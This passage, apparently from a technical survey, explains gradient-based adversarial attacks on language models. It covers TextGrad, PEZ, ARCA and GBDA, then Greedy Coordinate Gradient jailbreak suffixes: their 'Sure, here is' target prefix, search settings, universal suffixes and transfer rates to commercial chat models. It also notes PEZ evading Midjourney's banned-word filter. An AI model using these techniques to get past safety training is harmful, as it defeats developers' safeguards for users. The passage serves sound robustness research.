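T-PGD fooled four models on three datasets 93.6% to 99.3% of the time. When random noise with the same mean and variance replaced the gradient steps, the attack still succeeded on 47% to 57% of film reviews, so perturbing and decoding the text was enough about half the time without any gradient. Some successful attacks also changed the meaning of the review. Human readers gave the correct label to 92% of the original reviews but only 68% of the altered ones.

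*TextGrad*, by Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), jointly relaxes the choices of which positions to change and which tokens to put there. A masked language model first proposes candidate tokens for each position. TextGrad gives each position a number between 0 and 1 for whether to change it, and gives each candidate a weight, with the weights at a position adding up to 1. (Attacks on chat models from 2024 onwards use a similar constraint.) At every step, it treats these values as probabilities, samples 20 discrete texts, averages the gradients at those texts and uses the average to update the continuous values.

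Sampling actual texts to compute the gradient raised TextGrad's success rate against BERT, without restarts, from 78.3% to 90.3% on film reviews and from 54.2% to 68.9% on news articles. The full method, with restarts, reached 93.5% on the reviews, compared with 85.7% for GBDA, and took about a third as long. However, TextGrad could change at most a quarter of the words, while GBDA was constrained only by its penalties.

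The human evaluation results were worse than T-PGD's. Four annotators labelled 100 film reviews from successful attacks, and on average their labels matched the original ones only 43.5% of the time. Since there were only two labels, the annotators agreed with the supposedly fooled classifier more often than not.

### PEZ

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, wanted readable prompts for image generators and classifiers. Their method, PEZ, has the simplest update of the four. It keeps a continuous copy P of the prompt's embeddings and repeats three operations:

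1. Find the nearest actual token to each vector in P. Call the result P′.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at P′.
3. Apply it to the continuous copy: P ← P − γg, where γ is the step size.

At the end, PEZ converts P to its nearest tokens. It always computes the gradient at a prompt that someone could type, while P accumulates steps too small to change a token on their own. Wen and colleagues took the idea from training networks whose weights can have only a few values, where keeping a continuous copy of the weights works better than rounding after each step. Jang and colleagues had also described a "straight-through" version of Gumbel-softmax, which runs the model on an actual token and uses the derivative of the soft weights in the backward pass. In this version, lowering the temperature still reduces bias but increases variance, as *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) explains.

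In the three-token example, PEZ starts at A with a step size of 0.1. The gradient at A is (1, −1), so one step leads to (0.9, 0.1). A method that moved to the nearest token after each step would return to A every time. PEZ keeps updating a continuous copy of the prompt, which moves through (0.8, 0.2) and eventually reaches (0.5, 0.5), where the nearest token is D. D isn't at the minimum either, so its gradient moves the copy further. Two steps later D is no longer the nearest token, and the search then alternates between A and B. The final prompt has a loss of 0.5, while the best prompt seen has a loss of 0.32. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), which calls PEZ a version of projected gradient descent, keeps the best prompt from 3,000 steps.

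Wen and colleagues also measured how much worse prompts perform when restricted to actual tokens instead of arbitrary vectors. They optimised ten-token prompts for GPT-2 Large and compared them with continuous prompts.

| Prompt | Film reviews | News articles | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest token after every step | 87.6% | 74.4% | 87.8% |
| PEZ | 88.1% | 77.1% | 87.7% |
| Continuous prompt | 93.4% | 92.8% | 94.7% |

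PEZ scored less than three points higher than a method that returned to tokens at every step, and continuous prompts still scored 5 to 16 points higher than PEZ. That second gap can't be attributed entirely to discretisation error, because nobody knows how well the best possible ten-token prompt would do. Wen and colleagues also left out AutoPrompt's shortlist because it required extra forward passes, so the comparison doesn't show that PEZ beats AutoPrompt as Shin and colleagues designed it.

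One demonstration of PEZ was close to a jailbreak. The image generator Midjourney refused prompts that contained certain words, and PEZ found a prompt without those words that still produced the banned image.

### Why classifiers were easier

On a classifier, a few changed words are often enough. Hou and colleagues varied the share of words that TextGrad could change in a film review:

| Share of words | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
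|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 31.6% | 56.8% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 93.5% | 95.8% |

Yuan and colleagues reported an average length of 16.5 words for these reviews, so 5% is about one word and 25% about four. Guo and colleagues also found that most of their adversarial texts needed only a few changes, although Θ had a separate number for every token at every position.

An attack that changes few tokens has few positions where converting the weights back to tokens can go wrong. Suppose the attack works only with a particular token at each changed position, and its weights give each of these tokens a probability of one half. With three positions, one draw in eight is fully correct, so 100 draws will almost certainly include a success. With 20 positions, about one draw in a million is fully correct. An attacker who optimises a 20-token string from scratch has no original text to fall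 back on, and any position may end up as a mixture of tokens.

An attack on a classifier can also tolerate more error in the output. If the wrong label has a probability of 99% with the mixture and 90% with the actual tokens, the attack still works. If an attacker instead wants a particular reply of 20 tokens, and each token has a probability of 99% given the ones before it, the whole reply has a probability of 82%. If replacing the mixture with actual tokens lowers each token's probability to 90%, the probability of the whole reply drops to 12%.

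None of the four papers tested anything like this. Their language tasks all ended in a label, and the models had not been trained to refuse. Guo and colleagues thought GBDA might work on any model that predicts sequences of tokens, but it mostly failed on chat models in 2023, where both GBDA and PEZ did far worse than Greedy Coordinate Gradient. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) attributes GBDA's trouble with specific target prefixes (the opening words an attacker wants in the reply) to the precision it loses when converting weights to tokens.

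## Why text attacks failed on chat models, June 2023

In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues tried the best text attacks then available on a chat model, and the attacks mostly failed. Either the model was robust, or adversarial inputs existed and the attacks were too weak to find them. Much of their paper is about how to tell which was true.

They used GBDA, the continuous relaxation described above, and ARCA, a coordinate search published three months earlier.

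### ARCA

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, wanted to find a model's unexpected behaviours before its release. They searched for a prompt x and an output o with some chosen property, such as a French prompt that the model continues in English. The model had to produce o from x when it picked the most probable token at every step. Picking the top token has no useful derivative, so they maximised

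φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

where φ scores the property and λ sets how much the output's probability counts. The search can change tokens in the prompt and also in the output, if the output isn't fixed in advance.

ARCA (autoregressive randomised coordinate ascent) works like AutoPrompt but ranks the vocabulary differently before measuring the true objective for the top k tokens.

The gradient with respect to an output token captures only how that token affects the tokens after it, not how probable it is given the text before it. At the last output token, the gradient of log p is therefore zero. ARCA computes this missing probability exactly, for every token in the vocabulary at once, with a forward pass. When Jones and colleagues searched for harmless prompts with toxic continuations, without fixing the continuation, ARCA reliably found examples and AutoPrompt never did.

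ARCA also averages several gradients. HotFlip and AutoPrompt compute the gradient at the current token, but ARCA puts a number of random tokens in the position, computes the gradient at each, and ranks by the average. Jones and colleagues thought this would help because a first-order estimate gets worse with distance. The earlier example of a misleading estimate shows how. The true loss there was

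L(e) = e₁ − 2e₂ + 1.5‖e‖²

and the gradient at the current embedding, (0, 0), ranked the token at (0, 2) first although it was the worst of three. The gradients at the three candidates themselves are:

| Candidate | Gradient there | Score with the average gradient | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | (−2, −2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 2) | (1, 4) | 1 | 2 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | −0.75 |

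The average gradient is (−0.5, 0.5). Lower scores are better, so (0, 2) now ranks last. The other two tie, and measuring their true losses determines which is better.

To compare optimisers, Jones and colleagues fixed the output and searched only for a prompt, so any advantage ARCA had over AutoPrompt came from the averaging. The outputs were toxic comments of one to three tokens, the prompts had two to eight tokens, and the main model was a GPT-2 with 762 million weights. On three-token outputs, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Some of those outputs may have no prompt that produces them, so they also calculated success rates for only the outputs where at least one run of some method had found a prompt. Among these, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. With the names of US senators as outputs, the rates were 72% for ARCA, 58% for AutoPrompt and at most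 5% for GBDA.

### The same attacks on a chat model

In all these experiments the attacker's text came directly before the output. A prompt could therefore work as the first half of a phrase, as when GPT-2 continued "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott". A chat template rules this out, because the model reads

P_pre + X + P_post

where X is the attacker's text, P_pre is everything before it and P_post is everything after it. P_post always includes the marker that opens the model's turn.

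Carlini and colleagues took harmless conversations from Open Assistant, a dataset of exchanges between people and an assistant, and let the attacker add up to 30 tokens before or after the user's question. The attacker tried to make the model's reply begin with a toxic phrase of one to three tokens, taken from the collection of Jones and colleagues. An attack counted as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere in the reply. This differs a little from a typical jailbreak, because the user's question was harmless and the attacker wanted a particular insult or swear word rather than an answer to a forbidden request. They chose toxicity because a program can check for it by looking up words.

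| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after the question | GBDA, tokens after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 1% |

Carlini and colleagues describe LLaMA as trained to chat, unlike GPT-2, but without any explicit attempt at alignment. They describe Vicuna as a version of LLaMA trained further to avoid toxic output. Their link for Vicuna leads to StableVicuna, a variant trained with human feedback, so it isn't entirely clear which of the two they attacked. Even the 8% may be slightly too high, because in a few cases a model produced the phrase and then retracted it, once by adding that it was kidding.

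### What the template tokens change

The marker makes the task harder because it ends the attacker's sentence. The model then has to predict how an assistant's reply begins, whatever the attacker has written, and its training has made polite openings very probable. The attacker's tokens have to change that prediction from further back, with text in between that the attacker can't edit. Distance alone had a large effect with LLaMA, where moving the 30 tokens from after the question to before it cut ARCA's success rate from 61% to 2%.

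Carlini and colleagues attributed the low success rates to the fixed tokens. They noted that ARCA had succeeded less than 40% of the time on GPT-2 in the original paper, even with full control of the prompt, so it should do worse with less control. But their own success rate on GPT-2 was 84% with the marker in place. The improvement may have come from giving the attacker 30 tokens instead of at most eight. It may also have helped that GPT-2 had never learned what a chat marker means and would have read it as ordinary text. The fixed tokens are probably a much bigger obstacle in a model trained to begin a polite reply after them. The table doesn't show the separate effects of the marker and the alignment training, since every attack on Vicuna faced both.

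Later work found that successful attacks work through the template tokens. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, examined 1,000 successful jailbreaks of Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google. The suffixes came from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the attack that followed in July 2023. Language models use attention to pass information between positions in the text. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens between it and the reply, nearly all the jailbreaks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text made them fail only occasionally.

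Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, taking the attention outputs at the template tokens from a successful attack and inserting them into the model while it processed a failed attack on the same request. In most of the 300 pairs, the failed attack then worked. An adversarial suffix therefore has to change what the model computes at a few fixed positions. ARCA may have failed on Vicuna because it couldn't find tokens with a strong enough effect at those positions, although the experiments covered only suffixes from the later attack.

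### Testing the attacks on cases with a known answer

A success rate of 8% might mean that only 8% of the Vicuna cases had a solution. To check whether the attacks reliably found solutions, Carlini and colleagues borrowed a test from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022), which runs an attack on cases where an adversarial example is known to exist. An attack that fails on these cases will most likely overstate the robustness of whatever it is used to evaluate. Zimmermann and colleagues reported that their version could have exposed weak evaluations in 11 of 13 peer-reviewed defences that other attacks later broke.

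Carlini and colleagues built their cases by brute force:

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia, such as "Barack", and keep it fixed.
2. Put many different strings in front of it and record what GPT-2 outputs next. If there are too many possible strings of the chosen length, try a million random ones.
3. Keep the text if the output is nearly always the same but occasionally differs, and make the rarest output the target.

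After "Barack", the next token is almost always "Obama". With "The first name [" in front, though, the model would probably close the bracket. An attack on this case succeeds if it finds any string to put before "Barack" that makes "]" the next token, including one that brute force didn't find. Like the chat marker, the fixed text "Barack" separates the attacker's string from the output the attacker has to control.

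Carlini and colleagues set the target's frequency at one in a million and built eight sets of cases, in which the attacker controlled between 2 and 20 tokens. The attacks did so badly that the researchers also tried giving them extra tokens.

| Tokens allowed | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the brute-force solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
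| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% on this test by construction, so its score doesn't measure its efficiency. But if one string in a million works, a million random guesses, each taking one forward pass, would find a solution about 63% of the time. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows about 2.5 billion two-token strings. At that frequency, about 2,500 of them would work, but ARCA usually found none.

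The test shows that a failed search by ARCA or GBDA is poor evidence that no adversarial input exists, but it doesn't show that ARCA missed any on Vicuna. Dividing the 8% on Vicuna by the 11.1% in this test also wouldn't give a valid estimate of how many Vicuna cases had a solution. Carlini and colleagues ran the test only on GPT-2, because brute force takes so much computation, and they chose cases with rare solutions. The share of solutions ARCA finds depends heavily on the case, since it had succeeded on the same model 84% of the time with the toxic phrases.

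### The same language model with an image as input

Carlini and colleagues then attacked chat models that accept images. In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a projection maps those vectors into the token embedding space. The language model processes the results in the same sequence as the embeddings of the user's text. In LLaVA, the projection is a single matrix.

An image can act as continuous input because a language model's layers work on vectors. Text vectors have to be rows of the embedding matrix, while image vectors can be anything the encoder and projection can produce. Since no step between the pixels and these vectors picks an item from a list, the backward pass can run from the loss on the reply to the pixels.

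Carlini and colleagues used the standard attack on image classifiers, starting from an image of random pixels. They again used questions from Open Assistant and the toxic phrases of Jones and colleagues. They attacked LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4, and succeeded every time. They reported the average L2 distance from the starting image only to show how easy the attack was. It ranged from 0.86 for LLaVA to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. The distances for the other models were three to four and a half times LLaVA's, though Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable.

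Mini GPT-4 allows the most direct comparison between text and image attacks, because its developers left Vicuna's weights unchanged when they added the image input. Text attacks made this kind of model produce the attacker's phrase in 8% of cases, while image attacks succeeded every time, so alignment training had evidently not removed the behaviour.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) made a closer comparison in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, which appeared shortly before the paper by Carlini and colleagues. They used 5,000 steps of PGD to optimise an image to make 66 derogatory sentences more probable. They then combined the image with 40 harmful instructions, most of which had little to do with the sentences. For the text version, they used AutoPrompt's algorithm with the same loss and number of steps. The adversarial text had 32 tokens because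 an image takes up 32 positions in MiniGPT-4. The table gives the share of replies that contained the harmful content.

| Type of instruction | Ordinary image | Adversarial image | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity as a whole | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

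The text attack took about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss, even when PGD could change each pixel value by no more than 16 out of 255. On instructions about violence and crime, the model was safer under the text attack than with an ordinary image. But MiniGPT-4 complied with many of these instructions without any attack, so its safeguards were already weak. On a separate test of toxic continuations, the text attack did about as well as the image attack with the 16-out-of-255 limit (54.8% and 53.6%), despite its higher loss. Qi and colleagues wrote that no theory guarantees that images are easier to attack in general, and that better discrete optimisers might narrow the gap.

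### What an image attack can't show about text

When an adversarial image works, some sequence of vectors makes the language model give the harmful reply. A text attack needs a sequence made entirely of token embeddings, and there may not be one with the same effect. Qi and colleagues count about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible images of the size that MiniGPT-4 reads, compared with 10¹²⁸ texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Replacing each vector with its nearest token does not solve the problem, as the 2021 work on continuous prompts had found.

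Researchers can measure this loss directly in a model that converts images into tokens. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon, a Meta model that turns each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Gradients can't pass through this conversion, so they trained a small network to imitate it and optimised images through that network. One version of the network produced embeddings directly, and the other produced a weight for every token in the vocabulary.

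| Output of the imitation | Success with the imitation | Success with real tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Weights on tokens | 71.3% | 47.5% |

The images optimised through free embeddings failed completely once Chameleon converted them into real tokens. Those optimised through token weights kept about two thirds of their success, falling from 71.3% to 47.5%. This drop also weakens the claim by Rando and colleagues that images beat text on this model, because Greedy Coordinate Gradient reached 63.8% with text.

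### The conjecture

Carlini and colleagues ended by conjecturing that a better text optimiser "may be able to induce harmful output in an otherwise aligned language model". They thought so because language models were easy to attack through continuous input, and because existing text attacks missed solutions that were known to exist. Neither finding proves the conjecture, for the reasons given above, as they acknowledged.

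Another, simpler reason to expect that suitable texts existed was that people had already talked chatbots into harmful replies by hand, for example by telling ChatGPT they were researchers who needed samples of what a model shouldn't say. But nobody had an automatic search that found such texts reliably. Carlini and colleagues asked that any new attack pass their brute-force test before researchers relied on it to judge a model's robustness. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, published the following month, confirmed the conjecture.

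## Greedy Coordinate Gradient, July 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a text attack that made chat models answer most of the requests they would normally refuse. Two of the researchers, Carlini and Nasr, had also worked on the June paper. The attack leaves the user's request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix after it, a short string of tokens chosen by a search called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

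Zou and colleagues wrote that every part of the attack had existed before in a similar form, and that the combination made it reliable. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, trace GCG to "subtle modifications" of AutoPrompt and still use GCG as the baseline for newer methods.

### The target prefix

The attack needs a loss that falls as the model gets closer to complying. Zou and colleagues saw two problems with writing out a complete harmful answer and maximising its probability. A request usually has many possible answers, and the model may be more likely to give a different one. The answer would also be specific to one request, and they wanted suffixes that worked on many.

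They therefore fixed only the opening words of the reply, the target prefix. It agrees to the request and then restates it. For the harmless request "Write a poem about autumn", the target prefix would be "Sure, here is a poem about autumn". The loss is the negative log-probability of this prefix:

L(x) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the whole prompt, including the chat template and the suffix, and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the prefix. One forward pass gives the probabilities of all these prefix tokens, as with any fixed reply.

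The attack works because a language model's own words become part of its input. Refusals usually start in the first few words, so a reply that has already agreed to the request will probably go on to answer it. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand already knew this, and some told the model to begin with "Sure". But the loss covers only the prefix, so a model can write the prefix and then refuse, or write something useless.

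In attacks using images, it had often been enough to target only the first token of the desired reply. Zou and colleagues found that this was risky with text, because a suffix can make "Sure" more probable by changing the subject. For example, if the suffix tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke, the model may begin with "Sure" and then tell a joke. Restating the request in the target prefix makes this less likely, since a reply that introduces a joke won't mention a poem about autumn.

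The first token is still the hardest part. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.1% and each of the seven tokens after it a probability of 90%. The loss is then 7.6, and "Sure" accounts for 6.9 of it. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, tracked the loss at different positions in the prefix while GCG ran on Llama-2, a chat model from Meta. After 100 steps, the loss on the first token was still above 10, but it was close to zero when they optimised that token alone. They concluded that the other tokens in the prefix add noise to the search when progress on the first matters most.

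### One step of the search

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and repeats four operations:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the current prompt to get the one-hot gradient at every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the lowest predicted loss, using the same first-order estimate as HotFlip.
3. Make B copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
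4. Measure the true loss of each copy with a forward pass. The copy with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, with k = 256, B = 512 and 500 steps.

The table shows one step in an invented case with three positions, k = 2 and B = 3. The current loss is 5.0.

| Swap | Predicted change | True loss after the swap | Drawn by GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1, first choice | −1.4 | 5.3 | Yes |
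| Position 1, second choice | −0.8 | 5.1 | No |
| Position 2, first choice | −0.5 | 4.6 | Yes |
| Position 2, second choice | −0.4 | 4.8 | No |
| Position 3, first choice | −2.1 | 5.6 | No |
| Position 3, second choice | −0.3 | 4.9 | Yes |

HotFlip would make the swap with the best predicted loss, at position 3, and the loss would rise to 5.6. If AutoPrompt had reached position 1, it would measure both swaps there and find that neither lowers the loss. GCG measures the three swaps it has drawn and keeps the one at position 2, which lowers the loss to 4.6.

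In the full-sized search, 20 positions with 256 shortlisted tokens each give 5,120 possible swaps. GCG draws 512 of them at random, so it usually misses the best one, but it doesn't need the best one. The chance of drawing at least one of the best 51 is about 99.4%.

Because the draws are random, the token with the best predicted loss is no more likely to be in the batch than the one ranked 256th on the shortlist. GCG uses the gradient only to rule out tokens, more than 99% of the vocabulary at each position. It then runs forward passes to measure the actual loss of each candidate in the batch and keeps the one with the lowest.

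The published algorithm also doesn't compare the best new suffix with the current one. If all 512 swaps raise the loss, GCG takes the one that raises it least. It can therefore move on from a suffix that no single swap improves, where a search that accepted only improvements could get stuck.

### The change from AutoPrompt

At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position, then shortlists and tests swaps only at that position. GCG tests swaps at every position and uses the results to choose which position to change. Zou and colleagues called this a "seemingly minor change" but found that it had a surprisingly large effect.

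With the same number of forward passes, AutoPrompt can try every shortlisted token at one position, while GCG tries about 26 at each of 20 positions. GCG's approach is better if positions differ a lot in how much a swap can improve the prompt, because AutoPrompt can use a whole step on a position whose token already works well and has no good replacement. AutoPrompt's approach would be better if most swaps on the shortlist were useless and a few were very good.

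Zou and colleagues gave both methods 512 forward passes per step and shortlists of 256 tokens, which favours GCG slightly. AutoPrompt has only 256 different swaps to measure in a step, so at least half of its passes would repeat a measurement. GCG's random draws include about 487 different swaps on average. Some of GCG's advantage in the experiments may therefore come from measuring more swaps rather than from spreading them over the positions.

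GCG doesn't use ARCA's other improvement, which averages the gradients at several random tokens. Zou and colleagues thought a version of ARCA that searched all positions at once might do even better, but they used the simpler method.

### The cost of a run

A run of 500 steps with 512 candidates per step takes 256,000 forward passes to evaluate the candidates, plus 500 gradient computations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the same total number of queries per run. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) put the budget for two models at 513,000 evaluations, which matches 512 candidates and one gradient per model at every step.

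Measuring every single-token swap would take about 640,000 forward passes per step with a vocabulary of 32,000, or 1,250 times as many as GCG uses. Ehghaghi and colleagues count a GCG gradient as three forward passes, to allow for ranking the vocabulary. By that count, a step is equivalent to 515 forward passes and a whole run to 257,500, about 40% of the computation needed to measure every swap once.

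The gradient accounts for only about 0.6% of the computation, so making GCG faster requires measuring fewer candidates on the large model. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, did this by using the much smaller GPT-2 to discard unpromising candidates first. At each step, they compared the two models' rankings of a small sample of candidates and discarded more candidates when the rankings agreed. This cut the time per step on Llama-2 from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds, and the success rate rose from 69% to 81%. They thought the extra randomness might have helped the otherwise greedy search.

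At 9.2 seconds per step, 500 steps take about 77 minutes on an A100 chip. The same run takes about 40 minutes on Vicuna. Later hardware and software are faster. Timings in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) imply that plain GCG takes about 1.2 seconds per step with Llama 3 on a newer H100 chip, or ten minutes for 500 steps.

Researchers can run GCG on a hundred requests, but it takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than image attacks, according to Jain and colleagues. One to five gradient computations can be enough to attack an image.

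### Results on Vicuna and Llama-2

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, with two parts. The first has 500 harmful strings, which are 3 to 44 tokens long and average 16. An attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string. The second has 500 harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. Deciding this sometimes took human judgement. A language model without safety training wrote most of both parts from the researchers' own examples.

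Zou et al. tested four methods on the first 100 items of each part. The attacker's 20 tokens were the user's entire message in the strings test and came after the request in the requests test. All methods ran for 500 steps. GBDA and PEZ, the two continuous relaxations, optimised 16 sequences at once from random starting points and kept the best.

| Task | Model | GBDA | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
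| Exact string | Vicuna-7B | 0% | 0% | 25% | 88% |
| Exact string | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 0% | 3% | 57% |
| One request | Vicuna-7B | 4% | 11% | 95% | 99% |
| One request | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 0% | 45% | 56% |

(One passage in the paper gives 55% instead of 57% for strings on Llama-2.)

GCG was far better than the other methods at eliciting exact strings. Zou and colleagues also reported the final loss on these strings. For Vicuna, it was 0.1 with GCG, 0.5 with AutoPrompt, 2.3 with PEZ and 2.9 with GBDA. If these are averages per token, as is usual, they correspond to typical probabilities of 90%, 61%, 10% and 6% for each token of the string. An exact match requires every token to be right, so AutoPrompt's 61% is often too low for a string of 16 tokens.

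The relaxations did badly even with 16 attempts each. Zou and colleagues mention that the same models were relatively easy to attack with free vectors in place of tokens, which suggests that GBDA and PEZ failed because they had to produce actual tokens in the end. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the gap between a relaxed choice and a real token matters more in large, well-aligned models.

On individual requests to Vicuna, however, AutoPrompt succeeded 95% of the time, only four points behind GCG. AutoPrompt dates from 2020. ARCA, which had beaten AutoPrompt in earlier tests, made a chat model produce toxic phrases only 8% of the time in June 2023. A better optimiser therefore can't be the whole reason attacks on Vicuna suddenly worked.

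The goal had changed too. Carlini and colleagues wanted an insult or a swear word in reply to a harmless question, which is odd for an assistant to write in any circumstances. GCG aimed for "Sure, here is", which is how an assistant answers most requests, so the suffix only has to make the model treat a harmful request like the others. The two teams may also have attacked different versions of Vicuna, and success on the AdvBench requests was judged more loosely than by whether a particular phrase appeared. Producing exact strings is closer to the June 2023 task, and GCG's lead there is good evidence that the optimiser had improved as well.

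The figure for single requests to Llama-2 is less certain than the others. Zhao and colleagues reported 69% for GCG in the same setting, 13 points higher than the original paper's figure. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which may explain some of the difference.

Zou and colleagues also asked why nobody had built such an attack earlier, when the ingredients were available. They guessed that research on text attacks had focused on classifiers, where the main difficulty is keeping the altered text close to the original. Fooling a film-review classifier with a string of junk proves little, so researchers had little reason to look for such strings. Until shortly before, there were also no language models for which forcing a harmful answer was a worthwhile goal.

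The GCG paper has no results for the brute-force test that Carlini and colleagues had wanted every new attack to pass. GCG showed that adversarial suffixes exist for most of these requests, but when it fails, there may still be a suffix that works and that the search didn't find.

### One suffix for many requests

An attacker who runs a new search for every request needs 256,000 forward passes each time. Zou and colleagues therefore also looked for a universal suffix, a single string that works on many requests, including ones not used in the search. Researchers had pursued the same goal for classifiers in 2019 with universal triggers.

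The search is the same as before, except that it sums gradients and losses over the requests. At each suffix position, it computes a one-hot gradient for every request, limits each gradient's length to 1 so that no request dominates, and adds the gradients before making the shortlist. It then measures each candidate's total loss over all the requests.

Suppose there are two requests and three possible replacement tokens, with these predicted changes in loss:

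| Token | First request | Second request | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| C | +1 | −2 | −1 |

Token A looks best for the first request and C for the second, but B ranks first for the pair.

The search begins with a single request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than optimising for all the requests from the start. It also takes less compute, because each candidate suffix needs a forward pass for every active request. With 25 requests active, a step takes 12,800 forward passes.

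Zou et al. optimised one suffix for each combination of model and attack method on 25 requests, then tested it on 100 others. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt and GCG both succeeded on 98% of the new requests. On Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 84% and AutoPrompt on 35%. GBDA and PEZ never exceeded 6% on either model.

Oddly, GCG's universal suffix for Llama-2 worked on 84% of requests, while suffixes optimised for one request at a time worked on only 56%. The universal suffix may have done better because its search used many more forward passes, or because a suffix that already works on some requests is a better starting point for the rest than a row of exclamation marks. The difference may also be luck, since the 84% comes from a single suffix and the 56% from 100 separate searches.

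Liu and colleagues ran the many-request version of GCG on Llama-2 with the same suffix length and number of steps, but it succeeded on only 19.5% of new requests. They used different requests, from the 2024 benchmark HarmBench, and a trained classifier decided whether each reply was harmful. The two figures therefore aren't directly comparable, but GCG's success rate on this model clearly isn't fixed at 84%.

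They also tried longer suffixes with the same 500 steps. On Llama-2, going from 20 to 100 tokens raised GCG's success rate from 19.5% to 43.4%. On OpenChat-3.5, another open chat model, the same change lowered it from 69.4% to 56.0%. A longer suffix gives the attacker more influence over the reply, but the search has to fill more positions in the same number of steps.

A universal suffix may not require optimising on many requests. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* later found that suffixes optimised for a single request on a single model also work on other requests and models.

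### Several models and a shared vocabulary

The same procedure works for several models at once, provided that they have the same vocabulary. For two models, the combined gradient at a suffix position is

E₁g₁ + E₂g₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the models' embedding matrices, and g₁ and g₂ are the gradients at their embeddings. If the models use the same tokeniser, entry 501 of each product is about the same token, and adding the two entries gives the predicted effect of that token on the total loss.

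The gradients g₁ and g₂ themselves can't be usefully added, because Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B have embeddings of different lengths. Even if the lengths matched, the third number in one model's embeddings would have no particular connection with the third number in the other's. An attack that optimises embeddings directly therefore has no space common to both models, but GCG can use the space of one-hot vectors.

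If the models use different tokenisers, the entries of their one-hot gradients don't correspond either. Entry 501 may stand for "cat" in one model and a punctuation mark in the other, and the two models may split the same suffix into different numbers of tokens. The attacker therefore can't use the combined gradients to make a shared shortlist of token substitutions, but could still convert each candidate suffix to text, measure its loss on both models and add the two losses.

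### Transfer to commercial models of 2023

GCG needs a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish. Zou and colleagues therefore tested whether suffixes optimised on open models also worked on closed ones, a property called transfer.

The researchers made three suffixes from the same 25 requests. Two came from separate runs that each used both Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and the third also used two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tested the suffixes with 388 other requests on models available in mid-2023, including the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Developers have since replaced those models several times.

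| What the user sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The request and an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
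| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
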